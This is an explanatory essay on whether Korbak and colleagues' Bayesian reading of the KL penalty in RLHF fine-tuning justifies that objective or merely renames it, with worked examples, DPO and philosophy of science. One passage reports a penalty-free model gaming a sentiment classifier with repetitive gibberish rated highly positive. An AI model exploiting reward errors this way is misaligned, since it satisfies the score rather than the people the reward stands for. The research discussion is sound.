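# When a Bayesian reading justifies a training objective and when it only renames it

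## Bayes' rule, penalties and the fine-tuning of language models

Bayesian inference is a method of revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. Machine learning mostly proceeds another way: engineers choose a quantity, the training objective, and a computer adjusts a model until that quantity is as large or as small as it can get. The two overlap more than this suggests. Researchers have taken objectives that engineers were already using and proved that the model which does best on the objective is also the answer to some Bayesian calculation. A prominent example concerns language models. When developers train a language model on human ratings, the objective often includes a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, presented that penalty as part of an approximate Bayesian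 update. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.)

It is less clear whether a proof like this gives anyone a reason to use the objective. Judging that requires knowing what a Bayesian calculation involves and why engineers added the penalty.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 18 of the 20 and gives a false alarm for 49 of the 980 healthy people. So 67 people test positive, and 18 of them are ill. If a doctor knows only that a patient tested positive, the chance that the patient is ill is 18 in 67, or about 27%.

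There are two hypotheses in this example, "ill" and "healthy". The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the data: 2% and 98%. The *likelihood* is the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data. A positive result has probability 90% if the patient is ill and 5% if the patient is healthy. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis after the data: 27% and 73%. For a hypothesis h and data d, Bayes' rule connects them:

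p(h | d) = p(h) × p(d | h) / p(d)

The denominator p(d) is the total probability of the data, summed over all the hypotheses. Here it is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067, the 67 positive results in 1,000.

Sometimes people want one answer instead of a spread of probabilities. The *MAP estimate* (for maximum a posteriori) is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, or the highest posterior density when the hypotheses form a continuum. In the example, it is "healthy", even after the positive test. It leaves out the 27% chance of illness, which a doctor would presumably want to know.

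If the patient takes a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's, the old posterior becomes the new prior, and another positive result raises the chance of illness to 87%. A doctor who mistakenly entered the first result twice would also get 87%, and the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Bayes' rule multiplies whatever prior and likelihood a person supplies, so the posterior is only as reliable as those inputs.

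### Objectives and penalties

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest training objective is the network's average error on a set of examples, and training changes the weights to lower it. But engineers want the network to do well on new examples. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* distinguishes training error from generalisation error, which is the average error over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. Nobody can compute generalisation error exactly. A model is *overfitting* when it fits its training data more closely than it fits the underlying pattern, and techniques to combat this are called *regularisation*.

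One such technique is to add a penalty term to the error. The penalty grows when the model does something engineers distrust, and a coefficient sets how much error they will accept to reduce it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* gives the example of a model that makes predictions by adding weighted readings from two thermometers hanging side by side. Weights of 1 and 1 give almost the same result as weights of 501 and −499, so long as the thermometers agree. If they differ by a tenth of a degree, the second model's prediction moves by about fifty. Minimising error alone can still produce the second model, because tiny differences between the thermometers may happen to match noise in a small training set. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights prevents this. The sum is 2 for the first model and 500,002 for the second, so even a very small coefficient rules the second one out.

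This argument for a penalty is entirely practical. It mentions no prior and no posterior.

### KL divergence and variational inference

The penalty in language-model training applies to probabilities instead of weights. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and the penalty measures how far one such distribution lies from another. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*:

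KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) × [log p(y) − log q(y)], summed over all answers y

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over answers drawn from p, of the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under p to its probability under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the original model gives probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A new model that gives each answer one third has a KL divergence of 0.32 from the original (with natural logarithms). The divergence of the original from the new model is 0.30, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A model that always answers C has a divergence of 2.30 from the original, but the divergence of the original from that model is infinite, because the original sometimes gives answers that the other model never gives.

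Statisticians use KL divergence to avoid computing the denominator in Bayes' rule. The denominator is a sum over every hypothesis, which is infeasible to compute when there are very many hypotheses. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n data points into K clusters, where the sum has Kⁿ terms. With ten clusters and a hundred points, that is 10¹⁰⁰ terms.

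*Variational inference* replaces the sum with a search. The statistician picks a family Q of manageable distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior:

q* = the q in Q that minimises KL(q, posterior)

We can minimise that divergence without computing the posterior, because minimising it is the same as maximising the average log-likelihood under q minus KL(q, prior). Neither term contains the denominator that makes the posterior intractable. The first term favours hypotheses that explain the data well, and the second keeps q near the prior. The resulting q only approximates the posterior, and Blei and colleagues warn that it generally understates the posterior's variance.

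They also remark that "one need not be a Bayesian to have use for variational inference." The method approximates any distribution that is hard to compute, wherever it came from. So showing that a training procedure is variational inference doesn't establish that the distribution it approximates is a posterior anybody had reason to want.

### Fine-tuning from human feedback

A language model is first trained on a huge collection of documents to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Predicting text is not the same as giving good answers, and no one has a formula for "good". In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got around this with a three-step procedure that developers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback.

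The developers begin with a *base model*, written π0. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million weights. The base model generates several answers to each of many prompts.

Next, people compare the answers, and the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, on those comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post. They trained the reward model so that the difference between the two rewards matched the log odds of a person preferring the first. If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reward model predicts that people prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Adding five to every reward would change none of these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.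 Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's own outputs.

In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts a copy of the base model to earn high rewards. This copy, π, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

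J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π0)

where E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward when π writes the answers. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The three-answer example shows how much depends on it:

| New model | Expected reward | KL from base model | J with β = 1 | J with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as base model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One third each | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
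| Always C | 2.0 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.77 |

When β is 1, the model that spreads its answers evenly does best of the three. When β is 0.1, the model that always outputs C does best by a wide margin. When β is 0, no model can do better than one that always outputs C.

The penalty is a few years older than this procedure. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing melodies and then rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a given way of behaving. They wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real melodies and to continue producing varied ones, and they did not fully trust hand-written rewards. They called the pretrained network a "prior policy", so part of the Bayesian vocabulary was already in use. *Way Off-Policy Batch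 Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same penalty to chatbots that had to learn from a fixed set of conversations. The penalty kept the chatbots to realistic replies that the set was likely to cover, and it discouraged them from repeating a few stock phrases.

Ziegler and colleagues gave similar reasons. The penalty keeps the answers varied, and it keeps the model within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, and the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty and used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, the model produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. With a bonus for randomness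 but no pull towards the base model, it also produced gibberish. This is fairly direct evidence that staying close to the base model was what kept the text coherent, at least for this reward.

Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-weight model, trained with the whole procedure, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitating examples. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on practical grounds, because a model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

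Developers also drop the penalty when the practical reason for it weakens. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the makers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no such term. Many recent systems train on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Lambert considers rewards from these checks much harder to over-optimise than a reward model's scores. In one of Lambert's own projects, on models that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0.

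### What the Bayesian reading claims

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", and offered a derivation from first principles. J(π) is expected reward minus β times a divergence from the base model, while variational inference maximises expected log-likelihood minus a divergence from the prior. If the base model is the prior and the reward divided by β is the log-likelihood, the two objectives have the same optimum, and fine-tuning becomes an approximation to a Bayesian posterior. Korbak concluded that KL penalties "aren't a hack; they have a principled justification".

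The two formulas do match algebraically, but that alone doesn't justify the training objective. Someone who already believes that the base model is the right prior and the scaled reward is the right log-likelihood has an excellent reason to want the posterior. The developers in this history, however, chose the base model because it wrote fluent text, trained the reward model to predict which answers people like, and added the penalty because the results were bad without it. The base model and scaled reward may still be the right prior and log-likelihood, but the algebra can't show whether they are.

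Engineers adopted the objective because it works, and a later proof showed that it equals a Bayesian calculation. The question is whether the proof gives them a new reason to use the objective. The same question arises for weight decay, label smoothing and dropout, three standard techniques for training neural networks that also have Bayesian readings.

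## How the KL penalty becomes a Bayesian update

When developers fine-tune a language model with the KL penalty, the best possible model has an exact formula. It gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the *target distribution*. To compute it, multiply each answer's probability under the base model by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by Z, the total of those products over all possible answers. Bayes' rule has the same shape: a prior times a likelihood, divided by a total. (The formulas here leave out the prompt x, because the argument runs separately for each prompt.)

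### The derivation

Expected reward and KL(π, π0) are both averages over answers drawn from the new model π, so the whole objective is a single average:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π0(y)]

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π0(y) + β log Z

Now put the right-hand side in place of r(y) in the objective. The two terms containing π0 cancel, which leaves

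J(π) = β log Z + E[β log π*(y) − β log π(y)] = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Training changes π but not Z, so it can raise J only by lowering KL(π, π*). That divergence is zero when π equals the target distribution π* and positive otherwise, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π*. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, but the network with the highest J still has the smallest divergence from it.

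The two divergences are easy to confuse. KL(π, π0) is the penalty, some of which developers accept in exchange for reward. KL(π, π*) measures how far π still is from π*, so a lower value is always better.

Korbak and colleagues prove the result for β = 1, and Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the version for any β. The proof requires only that β is positive and Z is finite, so it holds whether the reward comes from human ratings, a book of music theory or a random number generator.

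In practice, programs apply the penalty to one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes estimating it from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. These differences add up to log π(y) − log π0(y) for the whole answer, so the algebra still holds.

### Why this has the form of an evidence lower bound

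Variational inference rests on a similar identity. For any distribution q over hypotheses,

log p(d) = [average log-likelihood under q − KL(q, prior)] + KL(q, posterior)

The last term is never negative, so the quantity in brackets can't exceed log p(d). Statisticians call log p(d) the log evidence and the bracketed quantity the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Maximizing the ELBO brings q as close as possible to the posterior.

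To illustrate the identity with the disease test, suppose a doctor ignores the positive result and leaves the probabilities at 2% ill and 98% healthy. The average log-likelihood is −2.938 and the KL divergence from the prior is zero, so the bound is −2.938. The log evidence is log 0.067, or −2.703. The bound is lower by 0.235, which is the KL divergence of the doctor's probabilities from the correct posterior.

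Dividing the fine-tuning objective by β gives the same structure:

log Z = [E[r(y)/β] − KL(π, π0)] + KL(π, π*)

The parts line up as follows.

| Variational inference | Fine-tuning with a KL penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis h | Answer y |
| Prior | Base model π0 |
| Log-likelihood of the data given h | r(y)/β |
| Evidence p(d) | Z |
| Posterior | Target distribution π* |
| Approximation q | Trained model π |

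The table has no separate row for the data d. Korbak and colleagues supply the data by inventing a yes-or-no variable for whether the model is "optimal" and treating "yes" as the observed value.

### The three-answer example

Take the answers A, B and C again, with β = 1.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Target probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.353 |
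| B | 0.2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.544 | 0.274 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.373 |

The products add up to Z = 1.983. The base model makes C one seventh as likely as A. C's two extra points of reward multiply that ratio by 7.39, so C ends up slightly more likely than A. In the same way, a positive disease test multiplies the odds of illness by 18, because a positive result is 18 times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one.

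The target's expected reward is 1.0196 and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.3352. Its score is the difference, 0.6844, which equals log Z, as derived. No other model scores as high. The model that gives each answer probability one third scores 0.009 lower, the unchanged base model 0.284 lower, and the model that always answers C 0.987 lower. Each gap equals that model's KL divergence from the target.

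### What Korbak and colleagues conclude

Korbak and colleagues argue that the derivation explains where the penalty comes from. Maximising reward alone means searching for the single best answer. With the penalty, the objective is to approximate a whole distribution, and that distribution is π* only if the penalty has exactly this form.

That is a good explanation for anyone who already wants π*. But the formula for π* includes π0, so the derivation assumes closeness to the base model whichever end it starts from. Someone who doubts that a fine-tuned model should stay near the base model will also doubt that π* is the right target.

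Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search, and they think it would still be undesirable. In a footnote they concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. They think the penalty explains why fine-tuned models stay fluent and varied.

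The penalty does discourage collapse, but this follows from the definition of KL divergence with no mention of a posterior:

−β × KL(π, π0) = β × (entropy of π) + β × E[log π0(y)]

Entropy is the average of −log π(y), and it is larger when a model spreads its probability more widely. So the penalty rewards variety, as well as answers to which the base model assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues had already described the penalty as an entropy bonus in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same a year later.

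The target can also be more or less varied than the base model. In the three-answer example, the base model has an entropy of 0.80 and the target has 1.09, because the reward is higher for answers that are rare under the base model. If A and C swap rewards, the target's entropy is only 0.40. A Bayesian posterior can be much narrower than its prior, so calling π* a posterior doesn't imply that it keeps the base model's variety.

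For most engineers, their most useful conclusion is probably that the choice of a target is separate from the method of approximating it.

A developer can specify the target in other ways. If a chatbot must never swear, the target can be the base model's distribution with the probability of every answer that contains a swear word set to zero and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. If C were the forbidden answer in the example, A's probability would rise to 0.778 and B's to 0.222.

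A developer can also reach the same target without training, for example by rejection sampling, which draws an answer from the base model, keeps it with some probability, and otherwise draws again. In the example, the developer keeps C every time, B with probability 0.368 and A with probability 0.135. The kept answers then follow the target distribution exactly, with probabilities 0.353 for A, 0.274 for B and 0.373 for C. Each kept answer takes about 3.7 draws on average. Separating the target from the method used to reach it helps diagnose bad results, which can come from a bad target or from a poor approximation to a good one.

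Ziegler and colleagues had used the same separation without the Bayesian vocabulary. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, they wrote down the formula for π* and estimated its expected reward by sampling many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their model's reward was still clearly below this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

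*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on the equivalence, citing Korbak and colleagues for it. Many of the most capable models are available only as a paid service, so outsiders can't retrain them. The method treats such a model as the prior. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small trained network to predict which will earn high rewards, and periodically drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, it beat methods that only change the prompt. With enough computation, it also beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which Hwang and colleagues ran on models they could retrain.

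This is evidence that the Bayesian reading can be fruitful. But the sampling method needs only the formula for π*, so it would work equally well if nobody regarded π* as a posterior. In their experiments, Hwang and colleagues also kept only the best attempt from each run, which differs from drawing one attempt from the posterior.

### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning at all. They borrow a form of argument from neuropsychology. If one patient has lost speech but kept memory, and another has lost memory but kept speech, the two abilities probably depend on different things. Applied to fine-tuning, the argument runs:

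1. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes language models degenerate.
2. Divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well.
3. So divergence minimisation, and not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of KL-penalised training.
4. So to call this training reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

For premise 1 they cite studies in which models trained only on reward lost fluency or variety in tasks including translation, dialogue and writing code. For premise 2 they point to Generative Distributional Control, in which developers specify a target directly and train the model to minimise KL(π*, π), with the arguments in the opposite order. The target can set requirements on the whole distribution, for example that half of all generated biographies be about women. A reward that scores one answer at a time can't easily express this.

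Korbak's thesis shows why this method isn't reinforcement learning, even though its training updates look like those of a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose reward is P(y)/π(y), where P is the target before division by Z. For any model π that gives every answer some probability, the average of that "reward" under π is the sum of P over all answers, which is always Z, so training can't increase it.

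The step to 3 is weaker than it looks, because the divergence minimisation depends on the reward through its target, π*. Without the reward, π* is just π0, and the best model is the one the developers started with.

Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they used an entropy bonus and no pull towards the base model, which is a bigger problem for the Bayesian reading. By the same algebra as before, maximising reward plus an entropy bonus is also divergence minimisation, with a target proportional to exp(r(y)/β) and a flat prior in place of the base model. So divergence minimisation can fail badly too, and here the base model was missing. That fits the ordinary, practical explanation of the penalty.

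The Bayesian account can also be criticized for only redescribing the objective. Korbak and colleagues complain that the reinforcement-learning description is correct only for one special reward, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)), and includes no reason for choosing it. Similarly, the Bayesian description is correct only if the likelihood is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). They introduce this as a simple way to turn a reward into a distribution and note that there are others, but their derivation includes no reason for choosing this one.

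"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also objects that the reinforcement-learning description doesn't cover methods such as Generative Distributional Control. Divergence minimisation does cover them, but it is a much broader idea than Bayesian inference. As the paper points out, ordinary training on example text also minimises a divergence from the distribution of the examples, and that doesn't require updating a prior. If the double dissociation argument succeeds, it supports describing fine-tuning as moving a model towards a target distribution, but it doesn't settle whether that target is a posterior.

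The reinforcement-learning description has also been useful. In the thesis, Korbak applies a standard reinforcement-learning technique to Generative Distributional Control, subtracting an average value from the reward to make updates less noisy. The method then met its constraints better and became more stable when each update used few samples.

### The limits they admit

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. They take the reward model as given, although it is only a proxy for what people want. They also say that the Bayesian perspective offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. One of these is β, which Korbak describes in his thesis as lacking "a clear meaning". This is a serious gap, because each value of β gives a different posterior from the same base model and rewards.

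They also mention a regularity that they can't explain. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π, π0) throughout training. The formula for π* partly explains this. When β is large, the target's expected reward exceeds the base model's by about s × √(2 × KL(π*, π0)), where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. But this compares the targets for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed models through training, and the derivation identifies only the best final model, not how training reaches it.

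For a similar reason, Korbak's thesis says that training with human feedback amounts to Bayesian conditioning only "in the limit". It distinguishes this from the stronger claim that the models developers get in practice behave like conditioned versions of the base model.

### Where the penalty came from

The probabilistic reading comes from KL control and is older than the use of the penalty on language models. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) summarises the class of problems Todorov introduced in 2006, in which the total cost is the cost of the states the system visits plus the KL divergence of its controlled behaviour from its uncontrolled behaviour.

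Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the optimal behaviour is the uncontrolled behaviour multiplied by an exponential of the negative cost, then normalised. This is the target distribution, with negative cost as the reward. They concluded that finding it is a problem of statistical inference. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) also treats control as approximating a posterior.

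Even here, much of the appeal of a KL cost seems to have been computational. Kappen and colleagues restricted themselves to costs of this kind and obtained a closed-form solution, which control problems seldom have. In Todorov's version, the solution comes from a routine matrix calculation.

Jaques and colleagues brought the objective to sequence generation in 2016. They stated it without deriving it from Bayes' rule, using a constant c in the role of β, and then derived learning algorithms from it. They set c to 0.5 for melodies because they thought the results sounded best.

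Their experiments also roughly test whether the theory made a difference. They compared two algorithms derived from KL control with a simpler one, which they called naïve, that added log π0 to the reward and had no entropy term. In 192 ratings by listeners, the naïve algorithm did about as well as one of the KL-control algorithms and better than the other. The comparison is imperfect because they put randomness back into the naïve algorithm when they generated the melodies. Staying close to the pretrained network mattered more. A network trained on the music rules alone drifted until the pretrained network assigned its notes about the same probability as randomly chosen ones.

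Ziegler and colleagues cited this work when they introduced the penalty into training from human feedback, but their reasons for using it were practical. They did state the formula for π*, but "without reference or derivation", as Korbak remarks. Stiennon and colleagues gave two of the same reasons: keeping the output varied and keeping it close to the reward model's training data. Neither group explained the penalty in terms of a prior or a posterior.

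The Bayesian explanation for putting the penalty into language-model training came after developers had adopted it, although the mathematics behind the explanation was available years earlier. That doesn't make the Bayesian reading wrong, since people sometimes find a good reason for a method after they have started using it.

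## What separates a justification from a relabelling

A proof that an objective has the same optimum as some inference problem is a *redescription* of that objective. Some redescriptions give people a new reason to use a method, while others, called *relabellings*, only describe it in new words.

### Four things a redescription can do

A redescription justifies a method in the strict sense when it *derives* the method from premises that people accept on other grounds. The disease test works this way. The 2% comes from counting the ill people in the town, and the test's error rates come from trying it on people whom doctors already knew to be ill or healthy. Nobody picked these numbers to reach 27%, so anyone who accepts them and the rules of probability has to accept 27% too.

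A redescription may also *explain* why a method works. Readers already have evidence that the method succeeds, and they learn from the explanation what its success depends on and when to expect it to fail.

Some redescriptions *translate* a method into another vocabulary. For example, the KL penalty can be rewritten as an entropy bonus plus a bonus for text to which the base model assigns high probability. Translations can save a lot of work, because people who know the second vocabulary can apply its theorems to the method, but they don't change the reasons for using it.

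Finally, a redescription may suggest new methods. Hwang and colleagues, for example, got the idea for a sampling method from the formula for the target distribution. If a new method works well in experiments, that is a good reason to use it, but the reading that inspired it could still be wrong.

Korbak and colleagues claim some of each for the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. The translation holds up well, and so does the advice to choose a target before choosing how to approximate it. The derivation still needs independent grounds for treating a scaled reward as a log-likelihood. (A theorem about updating on losses offers different premises and might do better.)

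### Every fine-tuned model is a Bayesian update of something

It is very easy to find a likelihood that turns one distribution into another. Take any model π, trained in any way, that never gives an answer the base model could not give. For each answer, let

L(y) = π(y) / π0(y)

Multiplying the prior π0(y) by L(y) gives π(y), and these products already sum to one. So π is the exact posterior for the prior π0 and the likelihood L.

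Suppose that training on the three-answer example produces a model with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Answer | Base probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Ratio divided by 4 | Base × last column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

A likelihood is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The largest ratio is 4, so the table divides every ratio by 4. The products in the last column add up to 0.25, and dividing them by that sum cancels the constant and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, as required. We can now describe the model as the base model conditioned on an event that has probability 3.6% given A, 100% given B and 25% given C. We can't tell from the arithmetic what this event is, but we can always give it a name, such as "approval".

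This model is bad because it mostly gives B, when the rewards were 0, 1 and 2 and C was the best answer. With β = 1, it scores 0.09 on the training objective, while the unchanged base model scores 0.40. Someone may have shuffled the reward labels, or the rewards may have come from a random number generator, but the model is still an exact Bayesian update of the base model. The condition that π can only produce outputs the base model can produce rules out almost nothing, because language models ordinarily give every string of tokens a nonzero probability.

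The claim that a fine-tuned model is a Bayesian update of the base model is true of every fine-tuned model, so it can't be a reason to prefer one training objective to another.

Korbak and colleagues make a stronger claim. They fix the likelihood before training as exp(r(y)/β), so only one model is the posterior for given rewards and β, and it isn't the model in the table. But their proof works for any rewards, so it is fair to ask which objectives it excludes.

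One way to find out is to reverse the arguments of the KL penalty, so that developers maximise expected reward minus β × KL(π0, π). With β = 1, the best model in the example then has probabilities of about 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51. By the argument above, this is also a Bayesian update, with a likelihood proportional to 1/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. But λ depends on the base model. With the original base model, the likelihood ratio of C to A is about 11 to 1. If the base model had given each answer a probability of one third, the same rewards would give a ratio of only about 5 to 1. A likelihood that changes with the prior is hard to regard as evidence. The disease test's ratio is 18 to 1 however common the disease is, and the usual KL penalty gives a ratio of 7.39 to 1 for any base model.

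The usual penalty, unlike the reversed one, allows a likelihood that depends only on the rewards. This counts in favour of the Bayesian reading, but only for someone who already has a reason to treat the rewards as evidence.

### The implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made a training method out of the same freedom. They started from the rearranged formula for the target distribution:

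r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z

Like Stiennon and colleagues, they equate the difference between two rewards with the log odds of a preference, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term β log Z is the same for each and disappears from the difference. The log odds of preferring y1 to y2 are then

β log[π*(y1)/π0(y1)] − β log[π*(y2)/π0(y2)]

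Everything here except β comes from the two language models, so developers can adjust π directly to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The quantity β log[π(y)/π0(y)] is the *implicit reward*, where π(y)/π0(y) is the ratio L(y) in the table.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function once we add a suitable constant for each prompt. The constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. Their subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and in this sense every language model is a reward model, including the bad model above. With β = 1, the bad model's implicit rewards are −1.95 for A, 1.39 for B and 0 for C.

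Those numbers can be checked against people's choices. If they were the true rewards, people would prefer B to C 80% of the time. In the example, people prefer C to B 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to show that those rewards are wrong. An implicit reward always exists, but whether it matches what people want has to be tested. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) points out that the reward's quality depends on the language model that expresses it and can suffer when the training data differ.

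GPT-4 preferred the new method's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. People who compared the two methods directly chose the new one's summaries 58% of the time. Other researchers have since built on the implicit reward, for instance in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) and, for training across languages, in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025).

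The formula for π* has been very useful, but it is less clear how much of that is due to reading π* as a posterior. The derivation needs the formula and the Bradley–Terry model, and neither requires a prior belief or evidence. Rafailov and colleagues do get a modest explanation from control as inference, which they use at one point to diagnose why PPO can be unstable. Leaving the log Z term out of the reward doesn't change the best model, but it can make the training updates much noisier.

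The method also has an ordinary likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to choices people actually made. This likelihood differs from the exp(r(y)/β) of the Bayesian reading. The method maximises it without putting a prior on the network's weights, so this is maximum-likelihood estimation.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar problem. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any observation, so a good fit may be only weak evidence for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines *predictivism* as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to accommodate it. Some philosophers have held that only predicted evidence supports a theory, while Keynes thought it made no difference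 whether the evidence was predicted or accommodated.

The distinction was originally about timing, and a prediction had to come before the observation. The philosopher John Worrall argued for another criterion, *use-novelty*, which depends on whether scientists used the observation to build the theory or set its free parameters. One of his examples is that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards. Astronomers had known this for many centuries before Copernicus, but it follows directly from his central idea that the Earth moves too, because the Earth sometimes overtakes another planet or falls behind one. The theory needs no special adjustment to produce the effect, so the effect supports the theory even though astronomers already knew about it.

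On this view, a Bayesian reading published years after the method can still justify it. But there is a problem if someone chose the prior, the likelihood or the scale to produce the familiar objective, because the match between the reading and the objective is then unsurprising.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), suggest that accommodation is defective only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting. Someone who draws a wiggly curve through ten points learns little about the eleventh, but someone who fits the same points with a suitable penalty on wiggliness may predict it well. The ratio π/π0 is about as flexible as a likelihood can be, since it has a free number for every answer. One guard against overfitting here might be to set the likelihood by some rule and then check whether the same rule explains a second method.

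### Four tests

The following tests draw on these ideas. They are the working criteria of this reference and not an established standard.

1. *Independence:* someone can fix the prior, the likelihood and the scale on grounds other than the fact that they reproduce the objective.
2. *Exclusion:* some objectives would fail the reading.
3. *Consequence:* the reading implies something that nobody built into it, and this turns out to be true.
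4. *Fidelity:* the algorithm that people run is the one the reading describes, or is close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

Independence is Worrall's requirement applied to training objectives. Exclusion rules out a reading so flexible that it fits everything, and a true consequence is the nearest thing to a successful prediction. Fidelity is needed because a theorem about the best possible model may have little bearing on the program engineers run, if that program stops long before reaching that model.

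A strict justification needs independence and fidelity. If the premises are sound and lead to the method people use, the argument is good even if it has no further consequences. An explanation depends more on consequence, because people usually judge it by whether it correctly indicates when the method will fail. A translation can be useful even if it fails independence and exclusion.

Two older cases show how the tests work when there is enough history to judge the outcome.

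### Least squares

Astronomers around 1800 had more measurements than they needed to calculate an orbit, and the measurements disagreed slightly. In 1805 Adrien-Marie Legendre published a rule for combining them, in an appendix to a book on the orbits of comets. The rule is to choose the orbit that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Legendre recommended it without appealing to probability, saying that it was general and easy to apply and that it kept extreme errors from having too much influence.

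Carl Friedrich Gauss derived least squares from assumptions about probability in 1809. Suppose that all values of the unknown quantity are equally probable before the measurements, and that errors follow the normal distribution, so that an error e has a probability density proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²). The logarithm of the posterior is then a constant minus the sum of the squared errors divided by 2σ². The most probable value is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squares, so least squares gives the MAP estimate for a flat prior and normal errors.

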